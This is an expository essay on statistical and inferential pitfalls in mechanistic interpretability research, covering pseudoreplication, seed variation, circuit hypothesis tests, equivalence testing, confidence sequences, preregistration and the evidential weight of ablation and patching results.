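Statisticians developed significance tests to draw conclusions about a population from a sample. In a medical trial, researchers treat a few hundred patients to learn about everyone with the same disease. An interpretability researcher usually samples prompts but studies only one network, so her p-value is evidence only about how that network behaves on other prompts, not about other networks.

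### A million prompts and one network

A trained network has fixed weights, so apart from tiny rounding differences it gives the same logits every time it processes the same prompt. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly what ablating a head does on that prompt. She is uncertain only about the prompts she hasn't run, and she can usually run more of them with very little compute. Patients in a clinical trial, by contrast, are expensive to recruit, and their responses vary from day to day.

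Sometimes a researcher can run the model on every sentence in the population. A template with 100 choices for the first name, 99 for the second, 10 places and 10 objects produces 990,000 sentences. If her claim is about those sentences, she can compute the average effect over all of them and doesn't need a statistical test.

If she samples instead, the number of prompts can make a negligible effect highly significant. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the preference for the right name by 0.01 logits on average, which changes the odds by about 1 per cent, and that the effect has a standard deviation of 1 logit between prompts. The z-score is the average divided by its standard error:

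*z* = 0.01 / (1/√*n*) = 0.01 × √*n*

With 100 prompts, *z* is 0.1 and the effect is not significant. With a million prompts, *z* is 10 and the p-value is below 10⁻²³, although the effect is the same size. Very few heads have an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly every head's effect would be significant. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows how large the effect is. With a million prompts, it runs from 0.008 to 0.012 logits, far below the 0.5 logits the researcher required of head 10.4.

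She has still studied only one network. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, calls this "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Counting the million observations as independent evidence for a broader claim is called pseudoreplication. The guide recommends counting observations at the level where the experiment independently redraws its conditions. For a claim about a training recipe, that means training more networks.

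### How much do three seeds show?

Suppose the researcher trains three networks from different seeds and finds the effect in all three. If a share *q* of the networks that this recipe produces have the effect, the chance of finding it in all three is *q*³. This is 5 per cent when *q* is about 0.37, so the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the share is about 37 per cent, and the result is compatible with most such networks lacking the effect.

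| Networks tested, all successful | Lower bound on the share with the effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure lowers the bound substantially. Four successes out of five give a lower bound of 34 per cent, which is less than the bound for three out of three. The calculation also assumes that the researcher defined success beforehand and reported every network she trained.

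She can learn more from a few seeds if she records the size of the effect instead of a pass or fail. With *K* networks and *n* different prompts for each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(*s*²/*K* + *v*²/(*Kn*)),

where *s* is the standard deviation between networks and *v* is the standard deviation between prompts within a network. More prompts shrink only the second term. If *s* is 0.3 logits and *v* is 1.5, one network with 77 prompts gives a standard error of 0.35. A million prompts reduce it only to 0.30, while five networks with 77 prompts each reduce it to 0.15.

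If she had run 1,000 prompts on each of five networks and treated the results as 5,000 independent observations, she would have calculated a standard error of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.14. With only one network she can't estimate *s*, so she can't calculate how uncertain she should be about the next one.

A sample of 59 networks is feasible if the networks are tiny, and Bugaud's blind test used 300. Sampling even 59 large language models is not feasible, so researchers who study one have to limit their claims to that model.

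What stability across seeds shows also depends on what the seeds control. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits for 100 image categories were highly stable across 40 seeds, with a worst-case overlap above 0.95. Those seeds controlled random choices in the search for the circuit, so the result shows that the search is repeatable, not that 40 separately trained networks would contain the same circuit.

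### Matching the unit to the claim

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation, and it depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | What she has to sample | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| This circuit works in this network on these 100 prompts | Nothing: she can compute the answer | None |
| It works in this network on prompts of this kind | New prompts | A distinct prompt or template |
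| Networks trained by this recipe contain such a circuit | New training runs | A trained network |
| Transformers contain such a circuit | Architectures, training data and training methods | A model family |

Even for a claim about one network, the number of prompts can overstate the amount of independent evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers the model generated from them, and counts each group as one unit. In one measurement, this reduced 670 rows to 52 units. If the rows within each group had been nearly identical, treating them as independent would have made the standard error about 3.6 times too small. The average would have looked much the same, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the confidence interval was too narrow. The researchers admit that they still counted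 rows in one analysis, where 195 rows came from 75 prompts.

Overlapping samples cause the same problem. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) compares models trained for different objectives. It shows that treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushes p-values far below 0.05, and it reports effect sizes instead.

Running more interventions on the same networks also doesn't increase the sample size for a claim about the training recipe. A researcher who ablates 500 components in each of five networks has five observations for such a claim, not 2,500. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) compares two methods within each seed, then calculates the uncertainty from how the difference between them varies across seeds.

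No such calculation is available for the last row of the table, because nobody has a list of all possible transformers to sample from at random. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would count as a representative sample of language models. Testing several model families is still worthwhile, since one clear exception refutes a universal claim. But a researcher who extends her result to transformers in general is relying on an argument about why they should be alike, which a confidence interval can't replace.

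### What carries over to another network?

As Trott points out, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 10.4 to do the same job after retraining. To test a claim about a head in a second network, a researcher has to describe the head by properties that a head in another network could share. Trott suggests five: what it does, when it develops during training, roughly where it sits, how it connects to other components, and what region its weights occupy.

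These descriptions may not generalize equally well across models. Trott examined heads that attend mainly to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds per size. In all four sizes, the heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their position varied considerably more, especially between sizes. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, so the study doesn't establish that they had the same effect on the models' output.

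*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) argues that researchers should not expect a circuit to generalise by default. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training). When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from another seed, or earlier in the same training run.

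The evidence they cite is mixed. One study found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, although the individual components involved kept changing. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), researchers searched 154 checkpoints from each of nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model for the heads that help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. According to Biderman and colleagues, the layers containing the most important heads differed between seeds. Other studies found that even the high-level mechanism differed, and that the networks' behaviour in unusual cases differed with it.

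Biderman and colleagues conclude that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description for a scientific theory. That seems right if the theory is about language models in general. But someone checking a particular model before its release needs to know about that model, so a result that holds only for it serves her purpose, as long as she doesn't present it as a discovery about how language models work.

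They also point out that researchers must choose how to treat differences between seeds. Averaging over seeds treats the differences as noise, but they are the finding if half the networks solve a task one way and half another.

### Six circuits and three null hypotheses

Most tests of circuits concern a single network, and for these the important question is what the null hypothesis claims. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests of an ideal circuit. In each one, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good:

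- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The circuit may win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters. Removing it changes the score more than removing a randomly added connection does, in over 90 per cent of comparisons.

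A circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Counting the share of one token (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
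| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a Python function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Completing a name (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, because they give the same output as the full model. It is unclear whether the Python circuit passes the minimality test. The main text lists it as a pass, but an appendix lists it as a fail and reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stood out from random ones.

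In the failed tests, the name-completion circuit scored higher than the full model on only 24 per cent of prompts, and the other three circuits did so on 3 to 10 per cent. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections from the name-completion circuit, and about half of those from the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

These results do not show that the circuits are arbitrary. In a more lenient test, the name-completion and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. This test has the usual kind of null hypothesis, that the circuit is nothing special, so passing it is positive evidence for the circuit.

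All of these tests hold the circuit fixed. Méloux and colleagues note that the tests don't measure how much the circuit would have changed if the researchers had searched for it with different prompts.

### Why a pass can mean too little data

A test can fail to reject a hypothesis because the hypothesis is true or because there are too few data to refute it. When the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, a researcher can make the circuit more likely to pass by running fewer prompts.

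With only ten prompts, the equivalence test rejects a circuit only if it wins at most once or at least nine times. A circuit that wins 24 per cent of the time, like the one for name completion, would pass about 73 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The one trained circuit that passed the independence test did so on a data set of 40 text sequences, so the test may have had little power.

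Large samples create the opposite problem. The independence test firmly rejected the later-year circuit, even though its measure of dependence rounded to 0.000, compared with 0.001 for the circuit that passed. These values aren't strictly comparable between tasks, but the p-values clearly don't rank the circuits by how much information remains after removal.

A standard equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference she considers unimportant. She assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and claims equivalence only if the data rule this out. She checks whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin, which amounts to a 5 per cent test on each side. Kousar and Zia's comparison of real and shuffled ablations in the smallest MambaVision model passed this test.

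In an equivalence test, a shortage of data counts against the claim. To show that a circuit outscores the model on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts, a researcher would need about 270 prompts for a 90 per cent chance of success, even if the two were perfectly matched. She has to fix the margin beforehand, because any confidence interval fits inside a wide enough margin. She should also state the margin in units that measure the size of the difference, such as logits. A test that only counts wins would fail a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt, and pass one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest.

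Large samples of prompts are easy to get, which is an advantage here. In the example with a million prompts, the effect of 0.01 logits is overwhelmingly statistically significant, but an equivalence test on the same data, with a margin of 0.1 logits, shows that the effect is too small to matter.

### Naming the population in advance

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state what every score for a mechanism averages over. The researcher specifies the quantity, the distribution of inputs, and the distribution of interventions. The method then gives a confidence interval for the average of that quantity over those two distributions.

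Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and made simpler versions of it by removing some of the 512 units in one layer. To test whether a simpler version worked like the original, Asiaee ran both on one image, replaced some of their internal values with values from another image, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. The result depended heavily on how many values were replaced. One version with 256 units agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, and 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, but reporting either one as the simpler network's overall fidelity would mislead readers.

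Asiaee's intervals also remain valid if the researcher watches the results as they arrive. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid only for one look at a planned sample size. If a researcher tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, her false-positive rate rises to about 19 per cent. Asiaee's intervals avoid this problem because they form a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore stop whenever she likes and still rely on the current interval.

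The simplest way to build an interval that allows constant checking is to divide the 5 per cent error allowance among all possible sample sizes, giving less to each later one, but this makes the interval wider. For a score between 0 and 1, a basic interval planned for 2,000 prompts extends 0.03 either side of the average, and this one extends 0.07.

In a better method, the researcher imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying her starting money by 20. The researcher rules out any value against which she succeeds. When the scores vary little, wrong values are ruled out quickly. For circuits that complete names in GPT-2 small, this narrowed the interval at 2,000 prompts to about 0.005 either side.

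That experiment measured recovery, the share of the lost preference for the right name that returns when the researcher restores a circuit's activations. Asiaee needed 102 prompts with the betting method, and 1,875 with the simpler method, to show that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90 per cent on average. A registered plan could use the betting method as its stopping rule instead of fixing the number of prompts.

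The certified average recovery can differ from the ordinary average. The method needs scores with known limits, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100 and any below zero as zero. If a circuit recovered 150 per cent on half the prompts and 50 per cent on the other half, the ordinary average would be 100 per cent and the certified average would be 75. Miller and colleagues found that recovery on individual prompts can fall far outside these limits, so the difference may be large.

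The intervals also cover only one network and the declared inputs and interventions. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, states this kind of limit well. It limits its inference from seeds to "optimization runs of this design", and the researchers add that generalising over participants and test items as well would need data they didn't have.

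### One task, several mechanisms

A precise average over a well-defined population can fail to describe any member of it. Suppose ablating a head causes a drop of 2 logits on half the prompts and no change on the other half. With 10,000 prompts, the average drop is 1 logit and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.98 to 1.02, but no single prompt has a drop close to 1.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that the same thing can happen to a whole circuit. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on addition and on remembering which object was in which box. A circuit found on one task worked badly on the other. The addition circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition but −0.17 on the box task, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

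They then mixed the prompts half and half and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as that of the separate circuits. But 15 per cent of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55 per cent only from the box circuit, with 28 per cent in both. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which could not be seen from the faithfulness scores.

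Addition and boxes are clearly different tasks. To see whether a single task can hide the same kind of mixture, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks. For name completion, they changed the number of people, switched between active and passive sentences, or replaced names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the score fell by more than sampling noise could explain.

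In 136 comparisons across three models, the circuits worked in both directions 43 times, in one direction 86 times, and in neither 7 times. One circuit in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object in a list and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. A researcher who averaged over all positions would have reported a circuit for "the task" without learning that its score depended on the position.

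The seven comparisons in which circuits failed to transfer in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When a circuit transfers in one direction only, one variant may need everything the other needs and a little more. The proportions also shouldn't be taken as typical of language models. Of the 136 comparisons, 101 involved the box task, and many shared a variant, so they are far from 136 independent observations.

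The size of the components matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and neuron blocks mostly reused the same parts from one prompt to the next within a task, while circuits made of single neurons mostly did not. So an average over prompts is more likely to describe individual prompts if the components are large. However, when circuits made of large components are similar on different prompts, the similarity may partly reflect the search method. With one search method, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while two search methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23.

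A researcher can guard against a misleading average by plotting the effect for each prompt and registering a separate prediction for each variant she can think of. To find other variants, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter on each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. In the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, this grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. In four of those cases, the resulting circuits also divided clearly by variant. In the other comparisons, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones, so Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses. To confirm one, a researcher would have to fix the rule for assigning prompts to groups, then test it on prompts not used to form the groups.

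## Does a correct prediction confirm the mechanism?

Suppose the researcher tests head 10.4 on enough sentences and the prediction holds. She then knows that replacing the head's output with its average lowers GPT-2 small's performance by at least 0.5 logits on sentences of this kind. But she probably wants to make a more interesting claim, for example that the head copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

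The test doesn't establish that. The head might carry only the information that the recipient was the second person mentioned, which later heads use to find the name. Or the ablation might disturb later layers in a way that has little to do with names, though her control head makes this less likely. The model's preference for "Mary" would also fall in both of these cases.

### How much is a pass worth?

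A pass supports the proposed mechanism only to the extent that it would have been unlikely under the rival explanations. Suppose the researcher starts out 30 per cent confident that the head copies the name, and expects a 90 per cent chance of a pass if it does. Let *r* be the chance of a pass if one of the rivals is right instead. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence after a pass should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *r*).

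| Chance of a pass if a rival is right (*r*) | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

If a pass was unlikely under the rival mechanisms, it raises her confidence from 30 to 79 per cent. If a pass had an 80 per cent chance under them, it raises her confidence only to 33 per cent. A fail would still have been fairly informative in that case, because a fail was unlikely under the copying mechanism. If the chance of a pass under the rivals was 90 per cent, she learns nothing from a pass or a fail. A prediction that is true by construction is worse still, because it passes whichever mechanism is right.

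Repeating the test on new sentences helps rule out luck, but not the rival explanation that the head carries the recipient's position. If that explanation were true, the prediction would almost certainly succeed again.

The 30 and 80 per cent figures are judgements, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones. But a researcher can't estimate *r* without first naming some rival mechanisms and considering what result each would have produced.

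### Does it matter when she made the prediction?

Philosophers distinguish predicting a result from accommodating one already known, much as Nosek and colleagues distinguish prediction from postdiction. Bayes' theorem has no term for when a prediction was made. If copying gives a pass a 90 per cent chance, that chance is the same whether the researcher worked it out before or after the experiment. Registration doesn't change that probability or *r*.

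Pre-registration does help protect readers from misjudging these probabilities. Suppose *r*, the chance that any one analysis passes under the rival mechanisms, is 10 per cent, but the researcher tries 20 analyses and reports one that passes. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one pass under the rivals is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Under the copying mechanism it is almost 100 per cent. The researcher's confidence in the copying mechanism should therefore be about 33 per cent, but a reader who thinks she ran one analysis will calculate 79 per cent.

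Adjusting the hypothesis can mislead readers in a similar way. Suppose her original idea was only that the head "does something with names", and it had ten equally plausible versions, each predicting a different one of ten outcomes. One version will fit whatever happens. If each outcome also had a 10 per cent chance under the rival hypotheses, the result doesn't support the original idea, which stays at 30 per cent. The ten versions shared that 30 per cent, so the surviving one started at 3 per cent. A reader who sees only that version might start it at 30 per cent and arrive at 81 per cent.

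The date of a prediction is evidence about how the researcher reached her conclusion, not about the network itself. Readers with a complete record of every analysis and every version of the hypothesis could correct for that process without a registration, but they rarely have such a record.

### Severe tests and weak theories

Some methodologists see more value in registration than this. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if the claim would probably have failed it if false, and she holds that only severe tests provide good evidence. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019) that the purpose of registration is to let others judge how severe a test was.

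Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is only as informative as the connection between the statistical model and the theory. If that connection is weak, better control of the statistics does little for the theory. They also see little reason to expect that preregistering a study will lead anyone to a better theory.

Lakens's side can accept all of this and reply that a good theory isn't enough. Even if a prediction follows from the theory, readers need to know whether the researcher could have found a way to report a pass whatever the result. Registration also makes a weak theory easier to spot, because the plan shows how loosely the prediction is tied to the theory.

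The critics' best reply is that the date of a prediction doesn't affect whether it follows strictly from a theory, and readers can check that by trying to derive the prediction themselves.

Predictions in interpretability rarely follow strictly from a hypothesis, because the hypothesis leaves open the ablation method, the metric and the cut-off. This makes Lakens's argument stronger than it would be in a field with exact theories. But a test's severity depends on how the claim might be false. If the true drop were exactly 0.5 logits, head 10.4 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the test is severe against the possibility that the effect is too small. The critics are right that it is hardly a test at all against the possibility that the head carries a position, and that registering it doesn't change that.

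### One small network and 45,543 interpretations

Researchers can seldom list every rival explanation of a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) came close by studying a network small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

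They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that still gave the correct answer on all the validation data when the rest of the network was removed. An interpretation qualified if each neuron in the circuit behaved like a logic gate, meaning that its activations divided cleanly into 0s and 1s that matched the gate's expected outputs for its inputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

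Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and answer yes if only the first is true. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and answer yes if either is true. They scored each match between neurons and steps by its interchange intervention accuracy. To measure this, they changed an intermediate step of the algorithm to the value it would have for a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and counted how often the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

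A researcher who registered the prediction that the first algorithm would score perfectly would have been right, and so would one who registered the same prediction for the second.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 among networks that had any. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

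Some of the 85 circuits may differ only trivially, because the criterion didn't require a circuit to be minimal. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit would give another perfect one. The task also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from added noise, so it offers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A circuit in a language model has to work on far more inputs, which might eliminate more rivals. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say somebody has to show it. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

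### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

The same accuracy score is even less informative when researchers can match neurons to steps more freely. The simplest match assigns each step of the algorithm to a group of neurons. A more flexible match first rotates the activations, so that a step can correspond to a direction involving many neurons. The most flexible match allows any reversible transformation, which researchers can learn with a second neural network.

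Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the transformation, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every layer could produce any of the possible outputs, given the right activations;
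- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable for most practical cases. The proof shows that a match exists but not that anyone could find it from limited data, so they also tried to learn matches. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a name-completion algorithm. The algorithm's one intermediate step records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned.

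With a powerful transformation, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. It also matched, though less well, the two smallest models after training, which never learned to complete names. A linear transformation came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained large model, and its score roughly followed that model's improvement at the task. One algorithm for a different task stayed near 50 per cent with every transformation the researchers tried, possibly because the most powerful one was still too small. In practice, researchers can't yet fit every algorithm to every network.

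The perfect matches also did not hold when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A registered prediction of high accuracy on new sentences with familiar names could therefore succeed even for a network that hasn't learned the task. The prediction would be more convincing if it required unfamiliar names and a clear advantage over a random network. Comparison with a random network also revealed the problem with the sentiment probes.

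Restricting the match to linear transformations avoids trivial results but assumes that the network stores information linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, and they have no principled rule for how flexible a match to allow.

### Interventions that work for another reason

Two papers from 2023 gave early warnings that an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

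In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that replace only part of a layer's activations, such as the part along one direction. They showed that such a patch can activate a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour, and so make the model behave as if a feature had changed.

A simplified example with two numbers shows how. Suppose the first number in a layer is −1 for one answer and +1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 for every ordinary sentence, though later layers would respond if it changed. The network computes the answer some other way. A researcher patches along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights both numbers equally.

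1. The original sentence has activations (−1, 0), and the sentence that supplies the patch has (1, 0).
2. Along the chosen direction, the two differ by 2/√2 = √2.
3. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the original activations, giving (0, 1).
4. The second number is now 1, so the later layers respond and the answer changes.

The researcher correctly predicted that the answer would change. But her direction combines two numbers, one carrying information that the network never uses and one that normally carries no information. She could discover this by patching each number separately. Neither patch would change the answer, because nothing uses the first number and the second is 0 in both sentences.

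Makelov and colleagues concluded that researchers need additional evidence when they use this kind of patching, not that they should give it up. Wu and colleagues, who had used a related method, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, they argued in part that their explanation still let people predict and control the model. That is a good defence of a tool for control, but it leaves open the possibility that the tool does not show how the model normally works.

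The other warning concerned research on where language models store facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers had looked for the location with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Other methods then change the fact by editing the weights, and researchers often took a successful edit as confirmation that tracing had found the right place.

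Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the score correlated at −0.13 with the strength of the tracing result. In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

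The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6, and above 96 per cent at the other layers they tested except the last. As with head 10.4, we can describe this using *r*, which was very high here. An edit at layer 6 would probably have succeeded wherever the model stored the fact, so its success was almost no evidence about location. Such high scores also left little variation for tracing to explain, although Hase and colleagues report similar results with other models, datasets and editing methods.

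They did find a connection when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. They still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study where information is stored, which is a different question from where to edit the model.

Later work raised doubts about the edits themselves. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that edited facts can revert when the prompt is paraphrased. An edit that works only on the original wording is even weaker evidence that researchers have found the stored fact.

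### Which causal claims does the evidence support?

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and argue that evidence of one kind doesn't justify a claim of a stronger kind. Observing a network can show that an activation is associated with a behaviour, such as refusing a request. Intervening can show that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on a particular prompt if the activation had been different.

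On this view, activation patching supports the claim that changing these heads changes the answer, but not that these heads are the mechanism, because other heads might be able to perform the same function.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 per cent were worded so that readers could take them as stronger than the evidence. The figure falls to 47 per cent if phrases such as "the circuit" count as naming conventions. Language models classified the claims, and different models agreed only moderately. The models also treated hedged claims as if they had no hedge. Joshi and colleagues therefore measured how easily a hurried reader could be misled, and they say that nobody should use the study to argue that the papers' findings are unreliable.

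Their treatment of counterfactuals seems too pessimistic for a network with fixed weights, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a head removed. The result depends on what she replaces the head with and what else she holds fixed, which is part of their point, but she can state those choices and run the experiment. It is much harder to show that no other mechanism would explain the result.

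Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a disclosure rule borrowed from economics. Researchers who make a causal claim should list the assumptions that connect their measurements to that claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." For example, a faithfulness score shows that a circuit reproduces the behaviour, but concluding that the circuit causes it requires further assumptions.

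They report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on these assumptions, and that 19 to 26 of the 30 offered a score as causal support without stating any of them. The first result is much weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and so could not have found a section in the main text. In a smaller audit of ten papers, one coder searched the main texts and found no such section, though six papers discussed the assumptions in part. The second result is a range because the count depends on how one resolves disagreements between the two coders.

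The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. The assumptions are also where a researcher will look when her prediction fails.

### What does a failed prediction refute?

A prediction about a circuit always depends on both the hypothesis and auxiliary assumptions about the ablation, the metric and other tools. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but logic doesn't determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

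Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind several common methods. The table adapts some of them to show how a researcher's prediction could fail even if she is right about the mechanism.

| Assumption | How a correct hypothesis could fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no other route to the answer | Another head takes over after the ablation | Ablate both heads together |
| The metric can register the damage | The score is already as low as it can go | Ablate something known to matter |
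| The dictionary has one feature for the concept | Several features share the concept, so removing one does little | Repeat with dictionaries of other sizes |
| The probe can read the information | It can't read even what the prompt states | Run a positive control |

The dictionary assumption is a serious concern for sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. The larger autoencoder's features could also be broken down into combinations of simpler ones. If a researcher predicts that removing one feature will stop a behaviour and the behaviour continues, the network may still use the concept as she thought, but the dictionary may have divided that concept differently.

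How far a failed prediction should lower confidence in the mechanism depends on how reliable the instrument is. Suppose again that the researcher is 30 per cent confident in her mechanism and that *r* is 10 per cent. With a perfect instrument, a fail lowers her confidence to 5 per cent. Now suppose the instrument has only a 70 per cent chance of working, and that a broken one gives a pass 10 per cent of the time whether or not the mechanism is correct. The same fail then lowers her confidence to 14 per cent. If a positive control first raises her trust in the instrument to 95 per cent, a fail lowers her confidence in the mechanism to 6 per cent.

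The right response to a failed prediction also depends on the researcher's prior confidence in the mechanism and the instrument. If she was 80 per cent confident in the mechanism and 70 per cent confident in the instrument, the failure should leave her 60 per cent confident in the mechanism and only 40 per cent in the instrument. It can therefore be rational to blame the instrument when a well-supported hypothesis fails, but a researcher who is merely fond of her hypothesis will reason the same way.

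Registration helps here because the researcher must decide beforehand which failures will count against the mechanism. She can set validity gates for the assumptions she doubts most and run the positive controls first. If she later thinks of a new excuse for a failure, she can test it separately, as Li and Sreedhar did with the timing of their extra sentences.

### Predictions on which the rivals disagree

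A correct prediction is much stronger evidence for a mechanism when the researcher tests a case where a named rival mechanism predicts a different outcome. Such a test is harder to arrange after each side has published its own experiments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in networks trained on a mathematical operation. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their different experimental methods prevented a direct comparison. If the two groups had agreed on an experiment and registered what each explanation predicted, they might have discovered sooner that both were partly right.

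Rival mechanisms that give the same answers may differ in their intermediate steps. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to decide whether any combination of true and false values could satisfy a logical formula. They concluded that it first reads the formula's clauses and then tries the possible combinations, of which there are only 32 because each formula has five variables. Faster methods exist for this kind of formula and would give the same answers, so the researchers couldn't have ruled them out from the outputs alone.

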